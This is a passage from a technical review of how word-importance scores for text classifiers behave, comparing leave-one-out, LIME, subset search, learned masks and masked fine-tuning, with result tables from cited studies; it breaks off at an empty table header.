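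The 0.81 figure is also an average over restored words only. On SST, BERT's first suggestion was a different word about half of the time, and the IM scores of the original words can be larger in those cases. Among the restored words, a likelihood of 0.98 limits the IM score much more than one of 0.55. The objection is therefore serious for words that BERT predicts almost with certainty, but it doesn't explain small IM scores in general.

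It also doesn't affect important words more than others on the short texts. BERT restored 41 per cent of the words that annotators highlighted on SST, compared with 49 per cent of all words, and the gap was wider on e-SNLI. Important words tend to be harder to guess. On MultiRC the highlighted words were slightly easier to guess than the rest, but annotators there marked whole sentences, so their highlights include many ordinary words.

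Pham and colleagues reject the option of fixing this by leaving the original word out of the average. For "hot", the other candidates have a total likelihood of about 0.0003, and "compressed" accounts for roughly a third of that. Rescaling these weights would make the score depend on sentences about people preparing "compressed air balloons" and even stranger things, which is the kind of unnatural text that IM was meant to avoid.

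### How much one missing word matters

The other diagnosis concerns why Kim and colleagues invented IM. They feared that removing a word from a sentence would distort the classifier's output. Pham and colleagues found that accuracy falls very little when one token is missing. The last row of the table, which is not from their paper, gives the fall expected if every correctly classified text contained exactly one token whose deletion made the label wrong, and nothing else affected accuracy.

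| | SST | e-SNLI | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on whole texts | 87.83% | 90.92% | 69.10% |
| Fall when one token is deleted | 3.52 points | 4.92 points | 1.10 points |
| Fall when BERT replaces one token | 2.20 points | 4.86 points | 0.24 points |
| Fall if each correct text had one decisive token | 4.39 points | 3.79 points | 0.23 points |

(The accuracy for SST is lower than the 92.66 per cent above because this set contains only full sentences, whereas SST-2 also includes phrases.)

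The small drops in accuracy are good evidence that deleting one word does not severely disrupt a BERT classifier. Broken grammar can explain only part of these drops, because deletion also removes information relevant to the label. But accuracy is a coarse measure, and deleting a word could still shift the predicted probabilities for many texts without changing their labels. LOO would record that shift.

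BERT replacement often leaves the text unchanged, which makes its comparison with deletion less informative. If Pham and colleagues used BERT's first suggestion here, only about 51 per cent of the replacements on SST changed the text. The fall of 2.20 points would then average about 4.3 points per changed text, more than the 3.52 points for deletion.

Single-word scores can be informative even though the average falls are small, because the average covers every token, including articles and full stops, and most tokens in a text should not matter. As the last row shows, the average fall on SST would be about 4 points if almost every review had a single decisive word and LOO identified it perfectly. The observed falls on e-SNLI and MultiRC are larger than that.

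The averages would fit equally well if a few texts had many decisive words and the rest had none, which would be less favourable. Two examples in the paper show how much individual texts can differ. The first is the review "Enormously entertaining for moviegoers of any age." The classifier labels it positive with a confidence of 1.0, and the confidence stays at 1.0 when any one of its seven words is deleted, including "entertaining", so every importance score is zero at the printed precision. More precise log-odds might rank the words, but the printed probabilities don't show which word the classifier used.

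The second example pairs the premise "Two women having drinks and smoking cigarettes at the bar" with the hypothesis "Two women are at a bar". The classifier predicts entailment with a confidence of 0.99. When Pham and colleagues delete each of the 18 tokens in turn, the label changes only once, when "women" is deleted from the premise. The resulting scores are very informative, although Pham and colleagues present the example as a case in which deletion rarely matters. Without "women" in the premise, the classifier predicts "neutral" at 0.93, so the probability of entailment falls by at least 0.92. Deleting "bar" from the hypothesis lowers that probability to 0.54, and deleting "at" lowers it to 0.84. No other deletion lowers it below 0.95. One label change in 18 deletions is 5.6 per cent, close to the average fall in accuracy on e-SNLI, so an average fall of that size doesn't rule out very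 informative scores for a single example.

The ROAR results support the same conclusion. Removing the top tenth of tokens by LOO score, about two words from a 20-token sentence, cut the accuracy of retrained classifiers to 74.59 per cent, while removing the same share at random left it at 89.22. If LOO scores had been nearly uniform on most texts, they would have ranked the tokens almost at random. The results show that LOO found words that convey sentiment, but not how much a single classifier relies on a word, because ROAR removes the top words from the whole dataset.

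Zhou and Shah tested LOO without retraining, using a RoBERTa sentiment classifier and sentences averaging 19 words. To compute comprehensiveness, they removed words in ranked order until the sentence was empty and averaged the drop in probability over all the steps. LOO scored 0.509 and a random ranking scored 0.218. They also subtracted sufficiency from comprehensiveness, which gives the area between two curves that Blücher and colleagues later proposed as a measure for images. LOO scored 0.469 on this measure and the random ranking scored 0.006.

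These are also averages over a test set, so a minority of reviews could still have flat scores. Zhou and Shah give an example of a sentence that should produce them, "This movie is great, superb and beautiful." Deleting any one adjective leaves two others, as in classifier B from the worked example. Their comprehensiveness results also show that the advantage LOO gets from being evaluated by deletion fades once many words are removed. LIME, which deletes several words at a time, scored 0.682. Neither they nor Pham and colleagues counted how many texts have near-uniform scores, the number an analyst would most want to know.

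### Longer texts

The strongest signs of uninformative scores come from MultiRC. Pham and colleagues report the average absolute score per token for each task.

| | SST | e-SNLI | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per text | 20 | 24 | 299 |
| Average absolute LOO score | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Average absolute IM score | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.02 |

Scores shrink as texts get longer, in line with Harbecke and Alt's suspicion. This would make sense if long texts repeat their evidence or contain more irrelevant words. IM scores shrink faster than LOO scores, perhaps because a longer context also helps BERT guess the missing word.

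But the table does not isolate the effect of length, because the tasks and classifiers also differ, and the MultiRC classifier is wrong on almost a third of its examples. The scale is also unclear. Pham and colleagues describe these scores as lying between −1 and 1, but the log-odds scores they print for single words reach 11.7. If they divided each text's scores by the largest score in that text, a low average would mean that a few tokens stand out from the rest, not that the scores are nearly uniform.

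The human highlights support the pessimistic reading. Annotators marked 16 per cent of the tokens in a MultiRC text, so tokens picked at random would match their highlights about 16 per cent of the time. LOO's picks matched 19 per cent of the time and IM's 18 per cent. On SST and e-SNLI, both methods were well above the equivalent chance level. The poor MultiRC results may be partly due to the annotations, which cover whole sentences, or to a classifier that answers without using the relevant passage. Still, these results give no evidence that LOO can find the important words in a 300-token text.

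Pham and colleagues suggest that IM may be more useful for phrases than for single words, because losing several words at once affects the classifier more. In their MultiRC results, for example, accuracy fell by 1.10 points when one token was deleted and by 17.85 points on LIME's altered texts, which lack about half of the original tokens.

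## Removing several words at once: LIME, subset search and learned masks

LOO misses redundant words because it removes only one at a time, which leaves the classifier a substitute. Removing the words together removes the substitutes too, as with the three adjectives of classifier B in the worked example. But even a short text has too many groups of words to test them all, so group methods need a way to choose groups, and most also need a rule for dividing a group's effect among its words.

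### Phrases

Adjacent words are the easiest groups to choose. Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, scored phrases at each level of a sentence's grammatical structure. In their example, a negative review containing "not interesting", LOO gives "interesting" a negative score because the review becomes less negative without it. Scoring the word and the phrase separately can show that the classifier treats "interesting" as positive and "not interesting" as negative.

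Removing a phrase doesn't help if the same evidence appears elsewhere in the sentence. The method that Jin and colleagues call Sampling and Occlusion therefore also changes the words around the phrase:

1. Keep the phrase and mask the words next to it (ten in the main experiments).
2. Use a language model to fill those positions in 20 different ways.
3. Run the classifier on each version twice, once with the phrase and once with padding tokens in its place.
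4. Average the 20 differences in the classifier's logit.

Unlike input marginalization, which varies the word being scored, this method varies the word's neighbours. Suppose 6 of the 20 versions of classifier B's review contain no praise apart from "superb". Removing "superb" lowers the logit by 6 in those versions and by 0 in the others, so the word's average score is 1.8, compared with zero under LOO. However, the language model has "superb" in its input when it generates neighbours, so it may add more praise, which would lower the score. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that evidence outside the resampled region can also keep the prediction saturated.

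They tested LSTM and BERT classifiers on SST-2, Yelp reviews and TACRED, a dataset of relations between people and organisations. Sampling and Occlusion beat ordinary occlusion in all eight comparisons. For BERT on SST-2, the correlation between phrase scores and human sentiment ratings rose from 0.41 to 0.66. The correlation between word scores and the coefficients of a simple linear classifier rose from 0.22 to 0.63.

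Both tests reward scores that match a word's usual meaning. On Yelp, a cruder version that used corpus statistics instead of a language model did even better on the word test, with 0.73 against 0.70 for BERT and 0.91 against 0.77 for the LSTM. The results are good evidence that the method shows how a classifier treats a phrase across many contexts, but weaker evidence that it shows whether the phrase mattered in a particular sentence, which is what an analyst wants to know when LOO returns zeros.

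### LIME: random groups and a linear fit

Redundant words are often far apart. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed removing random groups from anywhere in the text. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, describe how the standard software for this method, LIME, does it:

1. Choose how many different words to remove, with every number from one to all of them equally likely. Then choose that many words at random.
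2. Run the classifier on the remaining text, and repeat the process 5,000 times by default.
3. Give each shortened text a weight, which is larger when more of the original remains.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the classifier's probability from which words are present. Its coefficients are the importance scores.

The fit minimizes

Σ weight × (f(shortened text) − β₀ − β₁z₁ − … − β_d z_d)²

Here d is the number of different words, and zⱼ is 1 if word j is present and 0 if not. The weight is

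weight = exp(−(1 − √(share of words kept))² / (2ν²))

The bandwidth ν is 0.25 by default. A text that keeps half of its words then has a weight of 0.50, and one that keeps a tenth has a weight of 0.02. The software also adds a small penalty on large coefficients, which has little effect with 5,000 samples.

Step 1 makes LIME likely to remove redundant words together. The chance that a sample lacks all of k particular words is (d + 1) / ((k + 1)d), or about one in four for three words, however long the text is. The software also removes every copy of a chosen word. If a review contains "great" four times, LOO deletes only one copy at a time, while LIME deletes all four.

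For classifier B's six-word review, the formulas above give the following scores. (They assume unlimited samples and no penalty on large coefficients.)

| Method | Each adjective | Each noun |
|---|---|---|
| LOO | 0 | 0 |
| LIME, default bandwidth | 0.063 | 0.006 |
| LIME, equal weights | 0.169 | 0.020 |

LIME identifies the adjectives that LOO misses, but the size of their scores depends on the bandwidth. At the default setting, the three adjectives' scores add up to 0.19, while removing all three lowers the classifier's output by 0.4975. The nouns never change the output, but they get positive scores because LIME's linear model can't reproduce a rule that needs only one of the three adjectives.

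Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth. In one of their experiments, the word "came" counted against the prediction at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and in favour of it above 0.2. They also prove that LIME's scores stabilise as the number of samples grows, but their proof requires a sample size that rises with the ninth power of the number of different words in the text. Far fewer samples may be enough in practice, although the proof doesn't guarantee this for long texts.

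Ribeiro and colleagues warn that a linear model may not describe a highly non-linear classifier faithfully, even near the original text. They suggest measuring how well the linear model fits the samples and reporting the result to the user. For classifier B at the default bandwidth, the linear model explains only 26 per cent of the weighted variation in the output. Such a poor fit is a useful warning that words interact, but users can't see the quality of the fit from coloured highlights alone.

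LIME's scores depend on how much the classifier's output changes when words are removed. Mardaoui and Garreau prove that the scores are linear in the classifier's output, so if the output changes half as much for every group of removed words, the scores are half as large. Classifier C still gets scores of zero because it ignores the text and its output never changes.

### LIME's damaged texts, and BERT as a repair

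On average, LIME removes about half of a text's tokens to make a sample. Pham and colleagues measured how much accuracy their BERT classifiers lost on such texts.

| | SST | e-SNLI | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token deleted | 3.52 | 4.92 | 1.10 |
| LIME samples | 16.38 | 25.74 | 17.85 |

The larger falls mean that LIME has more to measure than LOO does, but they don't show how much of the fall comes from lost evidence and how much from broken text. On MultiRC, accuracy drops from 69.10 to 51.25 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from random guessing between two answers.

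Pham and colleagues tried to repair the texts by filling each gap with BERT's most likely word. They used 1,000 samples per text and tested the scores with ROAR. The table gives the retrained classifiers' accuracy on SST-2 in per cent; lower accuracy is better. The last column repeats their LOO results from the same test.

| Tokens deleted | LIME | LIME with BERT | LOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.51 | 73.99 | 74.59 |
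| 20% | 75.30 | 72.22 | 68.94 |
| 30% | 77.45 | 70.82 | 67.89 |

Filling the gaps improved LIME in every row. It also improved LIME in six further comparisons in which BERT replaced the top-ranked tokens instead of deleting them, although one improvement was only 0.09 points. Pham and colleagues conclude that realistic replacements help when a method removes many words, even though they didn't help LOO.

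Plain LIME did worse than LOO in all three rows, and LIME with BERT did better than LOO only in the first. SST-2 may be a poor dataset for showing an advantage of group removal, because many of its training examples are short phrases with little room for repeated evidence.

The methods rank differently on agreement with human highlights on SST. The F1 score was 0.5338 for LOO, 0.5677 for plain LIME and 0.5573 for LIME with BERT. Training BERT further on SST-2 before using it to fill the gaps didn't help (0.5566). LIME's advantage over LOO came mostly from recall, which rose from 0.61 to 0.69, as expected if LIME recovers some redundant words. The loss from adding BERT is small, and Pham and colleagues give no error margins for it.

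A fluent replacement can also mislead the classifier. If BERT fills a gap with "terrible", for example, it adds false evidence instead of just removing a word. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal removed random tokens from SNLI and SST-2 texts. When they averaged over replacements proposed by a language model, accuracy was regularly more than 10 points lower than with the best simpler methods, which were blocking attention to the removed tokens and replacing them with the mask token.

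### Searching for the most damaging group

LIME averages over many groups, most of which contain irrelevant words. Hase and colleagues instead search for the single group whose loss lowers the classifier's confidence most. Their Parallel Local Search works as follows:

1. Fix the number of tokens to hide, for example a tenth of the text.
2. Pick a random set of that size, block attention to it, and record the classifier's probability for its original label.
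3. Swap one hidden token for a visible one. If the search has already tried the new set, keep swapping until it reaches an untried one.
4. Run the classifier again. Keep the new set if the probability is lower than before, and otherwise go back to the old one.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until 100 runs are used up.

Ten of these searches start from different random sets and share a record of the sets already tried, for a total of 1,000 runs. The best set they find is the explanation. To optimize sufficiency instead, the same procedure looks for a small set of tokens that keeps the probability high when all the others are hidden.

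Hase and colleagues fine-tuned ten BERT classifiers on each of six datasets. Besides SNLI, SST-2, BoolQ and MultiRC, they used FEVER and Evidence Inference, which also pair a query with a long document. They hid tokens only in the document. The next table gives comprehensiveness, which is the fall in probability, in percentage points, averaged over hiding 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of the tokens. Higher is better.

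| Dataset | LIME | Random search | Parallel Local Search | Parallel Local Search, quarter budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 82.18 | 87.36 | 87.95 | 87.25 |
| SST-2 (short texts) | 52.42 | 56.11 | 56.28 | 56.14 |
| BoolQ | 52.02 | 55.78 | 72.78 | 54.85 |
| FEVER | 33.86 | 32.47 | 37.72 | 25.81 |
| MultiRC | 39.75 | 35.29 | 39.95 | 28.38 |
| Evidence Inference | 47.60 | 42.81 | 56.31 | 41.90 |

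Parallel Local Search has the highest score on every dataset, though its lead over LIME on MultiRC is negligible. On SST-2, where the texts were short enough to try every possible set, the search nearly reached the best possible score of 56.29.

Each search method had 1,000 runs for each of the four set sizes, or 4,000 per text, while LIME used 1,000 in all because one ranking of the tokens serves every size. When the search has the same total as LIME, as in the last column, its lead on BoolQ shrinks from 20.8 points to 2.8, and LIME wins on the three datasets with the longest documents. Hase and colleagues report this, and recommend LIME for comprehensiveness when the budget is small and the user wants several set sizes.

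The scores also favour the search because it optimizes the same quantity that the table uses to compare the methods. LOO wins the first step of a deletion test for the same reason. A high score shows that the search found a damaging set of words, but not that this set describes the classifier's ordinary reasoning better than LIME's ranking does.

Still, a damaging set is informative when LOO gives every word a score of zero. It proves that the classifier's output depends on the text, and the analyst can check this with one run. The BoolQ result shows that standard BERT classifiers often lose most of their confidence when the right tokens are removed together.

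Some of that loss may come from the model's odd behaviour on texts unlike its training data. Hase and colleagues say that such texts make both measures easier to optimize, because the search has more chances to find a set of tokens that pushes the model's confidence to an extreme. In the sufficiency results for Evidence Inference, for example, the tokens that the search kept gave an average probability 20.76 points higher than the full text did. The reduced questions that Feng and colleagues produced also made the model more confident than the full questions did.

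### What a search does with redundant words

When words are completely redundant, a local search can't improve its selection one token at a time, because the output changes only once all of them are hidden. Suppose a passage of 120 tokens contains classifier B's three adjectives, and the analyst asks for the three most damaging tokens. Only one of the 280,840 possible triples changes the output, so 1,000 runs will almost certainly miss it.

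If half of the passage is hidden at a time, about one random set in eight contains all three adjectives, so a successful set is easy to find. But that set also contains 57 other tokens, and the search doesn't identify which tokens mattered. A real classifier's output usually changes a little with each word removed, which helps guide the search. An analyst can also restore the hidden tokens one at a time and keep hidden only those needed for the probability to fall.

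A search for a sufficient set has the opposite problem. One adjective is enough to keep classifier B at 0.9975, so the search can return "superb" alone and omit two words that have the same effect. De Cao and colleagues raised a similar objection using a model that decides whether a sequence contains more 8s than 1s. Keeping a single 8 preserves the answer "more 8s", although the model counted all the digits.

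Hase and colleagues reply that the chosen objective is at fault, not the search. They are right, but this leaves the analyst to define what it means for a classifier to use a word. For redundant words, comprehensiveness is the better objective because it requires removing every substitute.

### Learning a mask

LIME and subset search repeat their computation for every text. Learned-mask methods do most of theirs in advance, by training a second neural network that then marks the important tokens in a new text in one pass. Berman, Merritt and colleagues (2026), in *What You Read is What You Classify*, adapted this approach from images to sequences of tokens. They claim that existing explanation methods either pick out scattered tokens or give many tokens a low importance, which is similar to the problem of near-uniform scores. They support this mainly with one LIME example and don't measure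 how often the problem occurs.

Their second network, the Explainer, gives each token a value between 0 and 1 for each class. The method multiplies the token's vector by that value before the vector enters the classifier. A value of 0.25 shortens the vector to a quarter of its length but keeps its direction. The classifier stays fixed while the Explainer learns to minimize the sum of four terms, all with equal weight:

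- Classification loss is the usual penalty for a wrong or unsure answer. It is low when the classifier still finds the correct label in the masked text.
- Entropy loss applies to the inverted mask, which shows what the original mask hides. It is Σ p log p divided by the number of classes, and is lowest when the classifier gives every class the same probability.
- Area loss is the average mask value for the correct classes plus the average for the wrong ones. It adds a penalty if the mask for a correct class covers less than a preset minimum of the text or more than a preset maximum.
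- Smoothness loss adds up the differences between neighbouring mask values and divides by the length of the text, so it favours continuous passages.

The entropy loss makes the method relevant to redundancy. In classifier B, a mask that shows only "superb" is enough to keep the classification loss low. But its inverse shows "gorgeous" and "brilliant", which keep the probability at 0.9975 and the entropy loss at about −0.009. A mask that covers all three adjectives leaves none for the inverse, and the entropy loss falls to −0.347.

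The smoothness loss, however, penalizes masks that select scattered words. A mask that gives classifier B's adjectives a value of 1 and the nouns a value of 0 has an average of 3/6 and a smoothness loss of 5/6, totaling 1.33. A mask over the first five words, including two nouns that the classifier ignores, has an average of 5/6 and a smoothness loss of 1/6, totaling 1.00. The maximum on the area can at best make the two totals equal. The loss therefore does not reward the Explainer for leaving out the irrelevant nouns.

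Continuous passages make more sense for DNA, the only data Berman and colleagues tested. Their classifier, a fine-tuned Nucleotide Transformer, assigns sequences of 250 tokens to a superkingdom, a phylum and a genus. The table gives its accuracy in per cent, averaged so that each class counts equally.

| Input | Superkingdom | Phylum | Genus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sequence | 99.05 | 97.39 | 71.67 |
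| Mask | 98.39 | 95.51 | 69.88 |
| Inverted mask | 46.70 | 28.21 | 5.71 |
| Mask rounded to 0 or 1 | 76.42 | 52.60 | 40.86 |
| Rounded mask, inverted | 44.85 | 26.20 | 4.92 |

Accuracy falls slightly when the mask is applied and sharply when the mask is inverted. Berman and colleagues take this as proof that the mask keeps the relevant information. But the average mask value was 0.73, and 67 per cent of the values were above 0.5, so the inverted mask kept much less of the sequence. A random mask of the same size would also give higher accuracy than its inverse, and they don't report results for one.

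Rounding the mask values is a harder test, because a person reading a highlight tends to treat tokens as either marked or unmarked. It cuts phylum accuracy from 95.51 to 52.60 per cent. Tokens with low mask values may have carried much of the evidence, or the classifier may perform poorly on vectors of zeros. Berman and colleagues partly checked the second possibility by cutting the sequences into separate marked and unmarked pieces and classifying each piece. Phylum accuracy was 49.92 per cent on the marked pieces and 31.68 per cent on the unmarked ones, so the marked pieces are more informative, but by a smaller margin.

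The method also requires a classifier whose predictions are uncertain when the input is empty. Berman and colleagues' classifier didn't meet this requirement at first because it averaged its final vectors over all the tokens, including masked ones, so they had to apply the mask again just before averaging. The overconfident models that Feng and colleagues studied might also fail this requirement. Berman and colleagues leave natural-language text to future work, so their experiments don't show whether learned masks would separate the words of a film review better than LIME does.

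### Costs and choices

LOO needs 21 classifier runs for a 20-token text. Sampling and Occlusion needs 800 to score every word, LIME needs between 1,000 and 5,000, and Parallel Local Search needs 1,000 for each set size. Hase and colleagues used one consumer graphics card on long Evidence Inference documents, and needed about 18 seconds per text for LIME and 36 seconds per set size for the search. The Explainer took 15 hours and 40 minutes to train, but then produced masks for 103,638 sequences in 20 minutes. Berman and colleagues measured 26 seconds per sequence for LIME, so it would have needed about a month to process the same sequences for each of the three levels of classification.

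Removing more words at once also makes the inputs less like ordinary text. A sufficiency test can hide 95 per cent of a document, and the classifier's output on the remaining fragments may have little to do with how it classifies whole texts. Training the classifier on partly hidden texts is the most direct way to reduce this problem.

Finally, the user has to choose how to divide the credit among words. LIME's scores depend on the bandwidth, a search returns an unranked set whose size the user picked, and a learned mask depends on the weights of its loss terms. Shapley values replace these settings with axioms that the user must accept. The fall in probability from removing a particular group of words doesn't depend on this choice, so an analyst who finds a redundant group can report that fall for the whole group instead of splitting it into separate scores.

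## Training the classifier on masked text

Removal methods run the classifier on texts with missing words, while ordinary fine-tuning uses only whole texts. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal proposed adding partly masked texts to the training data to correct this mismatch. They also gave a new argument for why unfamiliar inputs are a problem.

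### What readers expect from an importance score

Hase and colleagues argue that if an analyst replaces a word and a single trained classifier's output changes, the replacement caused the change. They are therefore unconvinced by the usual objection to unfamiliar inputs, that nobody can tell whether a drop in performance comes from the lost word or from the strangeness of the altered text. Asking what would have happened if masked texts had been familiar means asking about a different classifier, trained on different data.

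Hase and colleagues' own objection is that readers expect an importance score to reflect what the classifier has learned from its data about the evidence a word provides. Readers don't expect the score to depend on the developer's settings or on the random seed, which determines the network's starting weights and the order of its training examples. Borrowing a term from Jacovi and Goldberg, Hase and colleagues call an explanation socially misaligned if it conveys a different kind of information from the kind people expect.

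Their example is a BERT classifier trained on a sentiment dictionary, so that each input is a single word. If an analyst replaces that word with the mask token, only the mask is left, and the score is always

score of word = f(word) − f(mask token)

The mask token never occurs in the dictionary, so the training data do not determine f(mask token). Suppose two networks trained with different seeds both return 0.98 for "superb" and 0.02 for "awful", but one returns 0.95 for the mask token and the other returns 0.30. "Superb" then scores 0.03 in the first network and 0.68 in the second, although both give the word the same output, so a score near zero can result from random initialization.

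In this example, the accidental part of the score is the same for every word, so "superb" scores 0.96 higher than "awful" in both networks. In longer texts, the mask appears in a different context each time, so the accidental part can differ from word to word and change the ranking.

The argument shows that the seed can influence the scores, but not by how much. Hase and colleagues leave that measurement to future work.

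### Five replacement rules compared

Hase and colleagues tested whether some replacement rules disturb a classifier less than others. They fine-tuned ten BERT and ten RoBERTa classifiers on SNLI, each with its own seed, and did the same on SST-2. They then removed 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the tokens at random and measured accuracy under five replacement rules, taking higher accuracy as a sign that the altered texts were more familiar to the classifier.

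Blocking attention and inserting the mask token worked best. For BERT, the better of the two beat the third-best rule by up to 1.61 points on SNLI and 2.42 on SST-2. For RoBERTa, it did so by up to 5.48 points on SNLI and 4.72 on SST-2. On SST-2, zero vectors were up to 10.45 points worse than the mask token for BERT, and deletion was up to 4.72 points worse than blocked attention for RoBERTa.

Input marginalization, the fifth rule, was often more than 10 points behind the best one, but part of this gap probably comes from how the rules were tested, which makes it weaker evidence against marginalization. According to the paper's supplement, the other four rules each used ten random masks per text, and the majority prediction counted as the answer. Marginalization used only one mask because it was more than ten times slower. When each mask hides 80 per cent of the tokens, ten masks together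 leave about 89 per cent of them visible at least once (1 − 0.8¹⁰), so the majority vote draws on most of the text, while marginalization uses only a fifth of it.

The comparison is also more relevant to LIME and subset search than to LOO, because Hase and colleagues removed at least 20% of the tokens, while LOO removes only one, which is 5% of a 20-token review. Pham and colleagues found that deleting a single token lowered their BERT classifiers' accuracy by only a few points.

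### Counterfactual training step by step

Choosing a better rule reduces the problem, but Hase and colleagues got a much larger effect from changing the training. Counterfactual training works as follows:

1. Take a batch of training texts with their labels.
2. For each text, pick 5, 10, 20 or 50 per cent at random, and choose that share of the tokens to keep, also at random.
3. Make a copy in which only those tokens remain, for example by blocking attention to the others.
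4. Give the copy the same label as the whole text.
5. Train on the whole texts and the copies together, which doubles the size of the batch.

The fourth step can look wrong, because the missing tokens may be the ones that justified the label. But the classifier also trains on similar fragments with other labels. The loss is lowest when its output matches how often each label goes with the words that remain:

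f(visible words) = Σ P(hidden words | visible words) × P(label | all words)

The sum runs over everything the hidden words could have been, which is the conditional replacement rule. Input marginalization approximates this sum with a language model and hundreds of classifier runs. A counterfactually trained classifier estimates the same quantity in a single run, but only approximately, because most fragments never recur in the data. Feng and colleagues, by contrast, trained their models to make predictions that were as uncertain as possible on reduced texts, whatever evidence was left.

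Ideally, the masked training copies would keep the tokens that a real explanation selects, but this could require up to 1,000 times as many model runs. Hase and colleagues tried using real explanations only in the last round of training, but the explanations kept changing along with the weights. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency were sometimes close to those of ordinary classifiers, which they take as a sign that this training made the classifier less robust than training on random copies does.

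Across six datasets, counterfactual training lowered accuracy on whole texts by 0.7 points on average. The largest loss was 1.46 points, on Evidence Inference, while accuracy on FEVER rose by 0.06 points. These figures come from the best of ten seeds for each dataset, and the confidence intervals for classifiers trained with and without counterfactual training overlap on every dataset.

The gain was much larger. For BERT on SNLI, accuracy on texts with missing tokens rose by up to 22.9 points. The choice of replacement rule then made almost no difference, although zero vectors were still 2.23 points worse than blocked attention with 80 per cent of the tokens removed.

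LOO benefits less directly. The training copies keep at most half of their tokens, while LOO keeps 19 of the 20 tokens in a short review. That text falls between the whole texts and the copies, so the classifier has not trained on anything quite like it.

### Why comprehensiveness falls

A classifier that copes well with missing words reacts less to their removal, and weak reactions make LOO scores nearly uniform. The effect is clear in the tests of explanations. The table shows results for random search, which tries up to 1,000 random sets of tokens and keeps the best one. All values are in percentage points of probability. Higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency are better.

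| Dataset | Comprehensiveness, ordinary | Comprehensiveness, counterfactual | Sufficiency, ordinary | Sufficiency, counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 87.36 | 84.63 | −1.54 | 15.38 |
| SST-2 (short texts) | 56.11 | 48.98 | −0.91 | 2.70 |
| BoolQ | 55.78 | 31.62 | −0.58 | −2.51 |
| FEVER | 32.47 | 18.84 | −1.51 | −1.24 |
| MultiRC | 35.29 | 22.19 | −7.42 | −5.97 |
| Evidence Inference | 42.81 | 26.48 | −17.05 | −12.69 |

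Comprehensiveness fell on every dataset, and on BoolQ it fell by 24 points. A less successful search can't explain this, because on SST-2, where the supplement also reports a search of every possible set, the best achievable value fell from 56.29 to 49.26.

Hase and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar inputs had inflated the earlier values by making it easier for a search to find extreme outputs. They consider it a mistake to prefer ordinary classifiers for seeming easier to explain.

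The BoolQ results give this reading some support. With Parallel Local Search, the probability that ordinary classifiers gave the original answer fell by 72.78 points on average, to at most about 0.27. BoolQ has only two answers, so the classifiers had become fairly confident in the other one, whereas losing evidence should normally make a classifier unsure. After counterfactual training, the average fall was 47.80 points, which is compatible with an output near 0.5.

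But counterfactual training may also have changed which words the classifier uses. Suppose an ordinary classifier relies on "superb" alone and returns 0.9975 for "Superb cast, gorgeous photography, brilliant script". Without "superb" it returns 0.5, so the word's LOO score is 0.4975. Counterfactual training adds copies of positive reviews in which "superb" is missing but the label is still "positive". To classify these copies correctly, the classifier has to learn to use "gorgeous" and "brilliant" as well. It may end up like classifier B in the worked example, where any one adjective is enough and all three score zero. The scores would then be correct for both classifiers, and they would differ because the training had made the adjectives redundant.

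The sufficiency results help decide between these readings on some datasets. On SNLI, the best fragments gave ordinary classifiers slightly more confidence than the whole text did, but after counterfactual training they gave 15 points less than the whole text. If the training had only made the classifiers more redundant, a small part of the text should have supported the prediction at least as well as before. The classifiers had apparently learned to be less sure when evidence was missing, as the authors' reading implies.

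However, comprehensiveness hardly changed on SNLI, so there was little for either interpretation to explain. Comprehensiveness fell most on the four datasets with long documents, where sufficiency changed by less than 5 points and remained negative. A few tokens were still enough to sustain the prediction, which is what redundancy would produce.

Differences in confidence on whole texts could also contribute, since a probability that starts at 0.85 can fall less far than one that starts at 0.99. Log-odds would help check this, but the supplement reports log-odds versions of both measures only for counterfactually trained classifiers on two datasets.

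To separate the two readings, an experimenter could write pairs of natural reviews that differ in a single piece of evidence, such as "The cast is superb and the script is brilliant" and "The cast is large and the script is brilliant". Both sentences are ordinary English with no word deleted or masked, so neither classifier receives an unfamiliar input. If the two classifiers respond equally to the change, in log-odds and over many pairs and seeds, then the difference in comprehensiveness came from unfamiliar inputs. If the counterfactually trained classifier still responds less, it has become more redundant. Both effects could be present at once, and the size of each response would show how much each contributes.

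### Masking at every rate

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, used a similar method whose training distribution also includes the inputs for LOO. Their masked fine-tuning leaves half of each batch unmasked. For each text in the other half, it draws a random rate between 0 and 100 per cent and replaces that share of the tokens with the mask token. About one in 20 of the masked versions of a 20-token review then has exactly one mask, as LOO requires.

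In tests of two sizes of RoBERTa on 16 datasets, with five seeds each, masked fine-tuning reportedly caused no loss of performance on whole texts. Training on masked texts alone lowered performance and often failed to converge. Masked fine-tuning needed about twice as many passes through the data as ordinary fine-tuning. On two synthetic reasoning tasks, the larger model also failed to converge in as many as three of the five runs.

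One of their checks tests the social-misalignment argument almost directly. Masking every token leaves only the length of the text, so a classifier should do at least as well as one that always picks the most common label. Ordinary fine-tuned classifiers did worse than that, while those with masked fine-tuning reached the expected level. An ordinary classifier's output on fully masked text is therefore a poor baseline for measuring what a word adds, because it doesn't even reflect how common each label is in the data.

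A second check, MaSF, statistically compares a network's internal vectors for a new text with those for validation texts. Masked texts passed consistently only after masked fine-tuning. Passing doesn't prove that a text is familiar, since the test can only detect a mismatch. Madsen and colleagues suspect that ordinary fine-tuning on BoolQ, which has only 7,542 examples, does not make RoBERTa completely forget the mask token. This counts slightly against the claim that unfamiliar inputs inflated comprehensiveness, because comprehensiveness fell most on BoolQ. But Hase and colleagues used BERT and blocked attention, so the two results are not directly comparable.

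Madsen and colleagues then tested how well different importance scores rank the tokens. They masked the highest-scoring tokens, recalculated the scores for the remaining text, and repeated this until every token was masked. The table gives the area between the resulting performance curve and the curve for random masking, in per cent, where higher is better. The signed versions distinguish words that support the label from words that count against it, while the absolute version does not.

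| Method | SST-2 | bAbI-2 (synthetic reasoning) |
|---|---|---|
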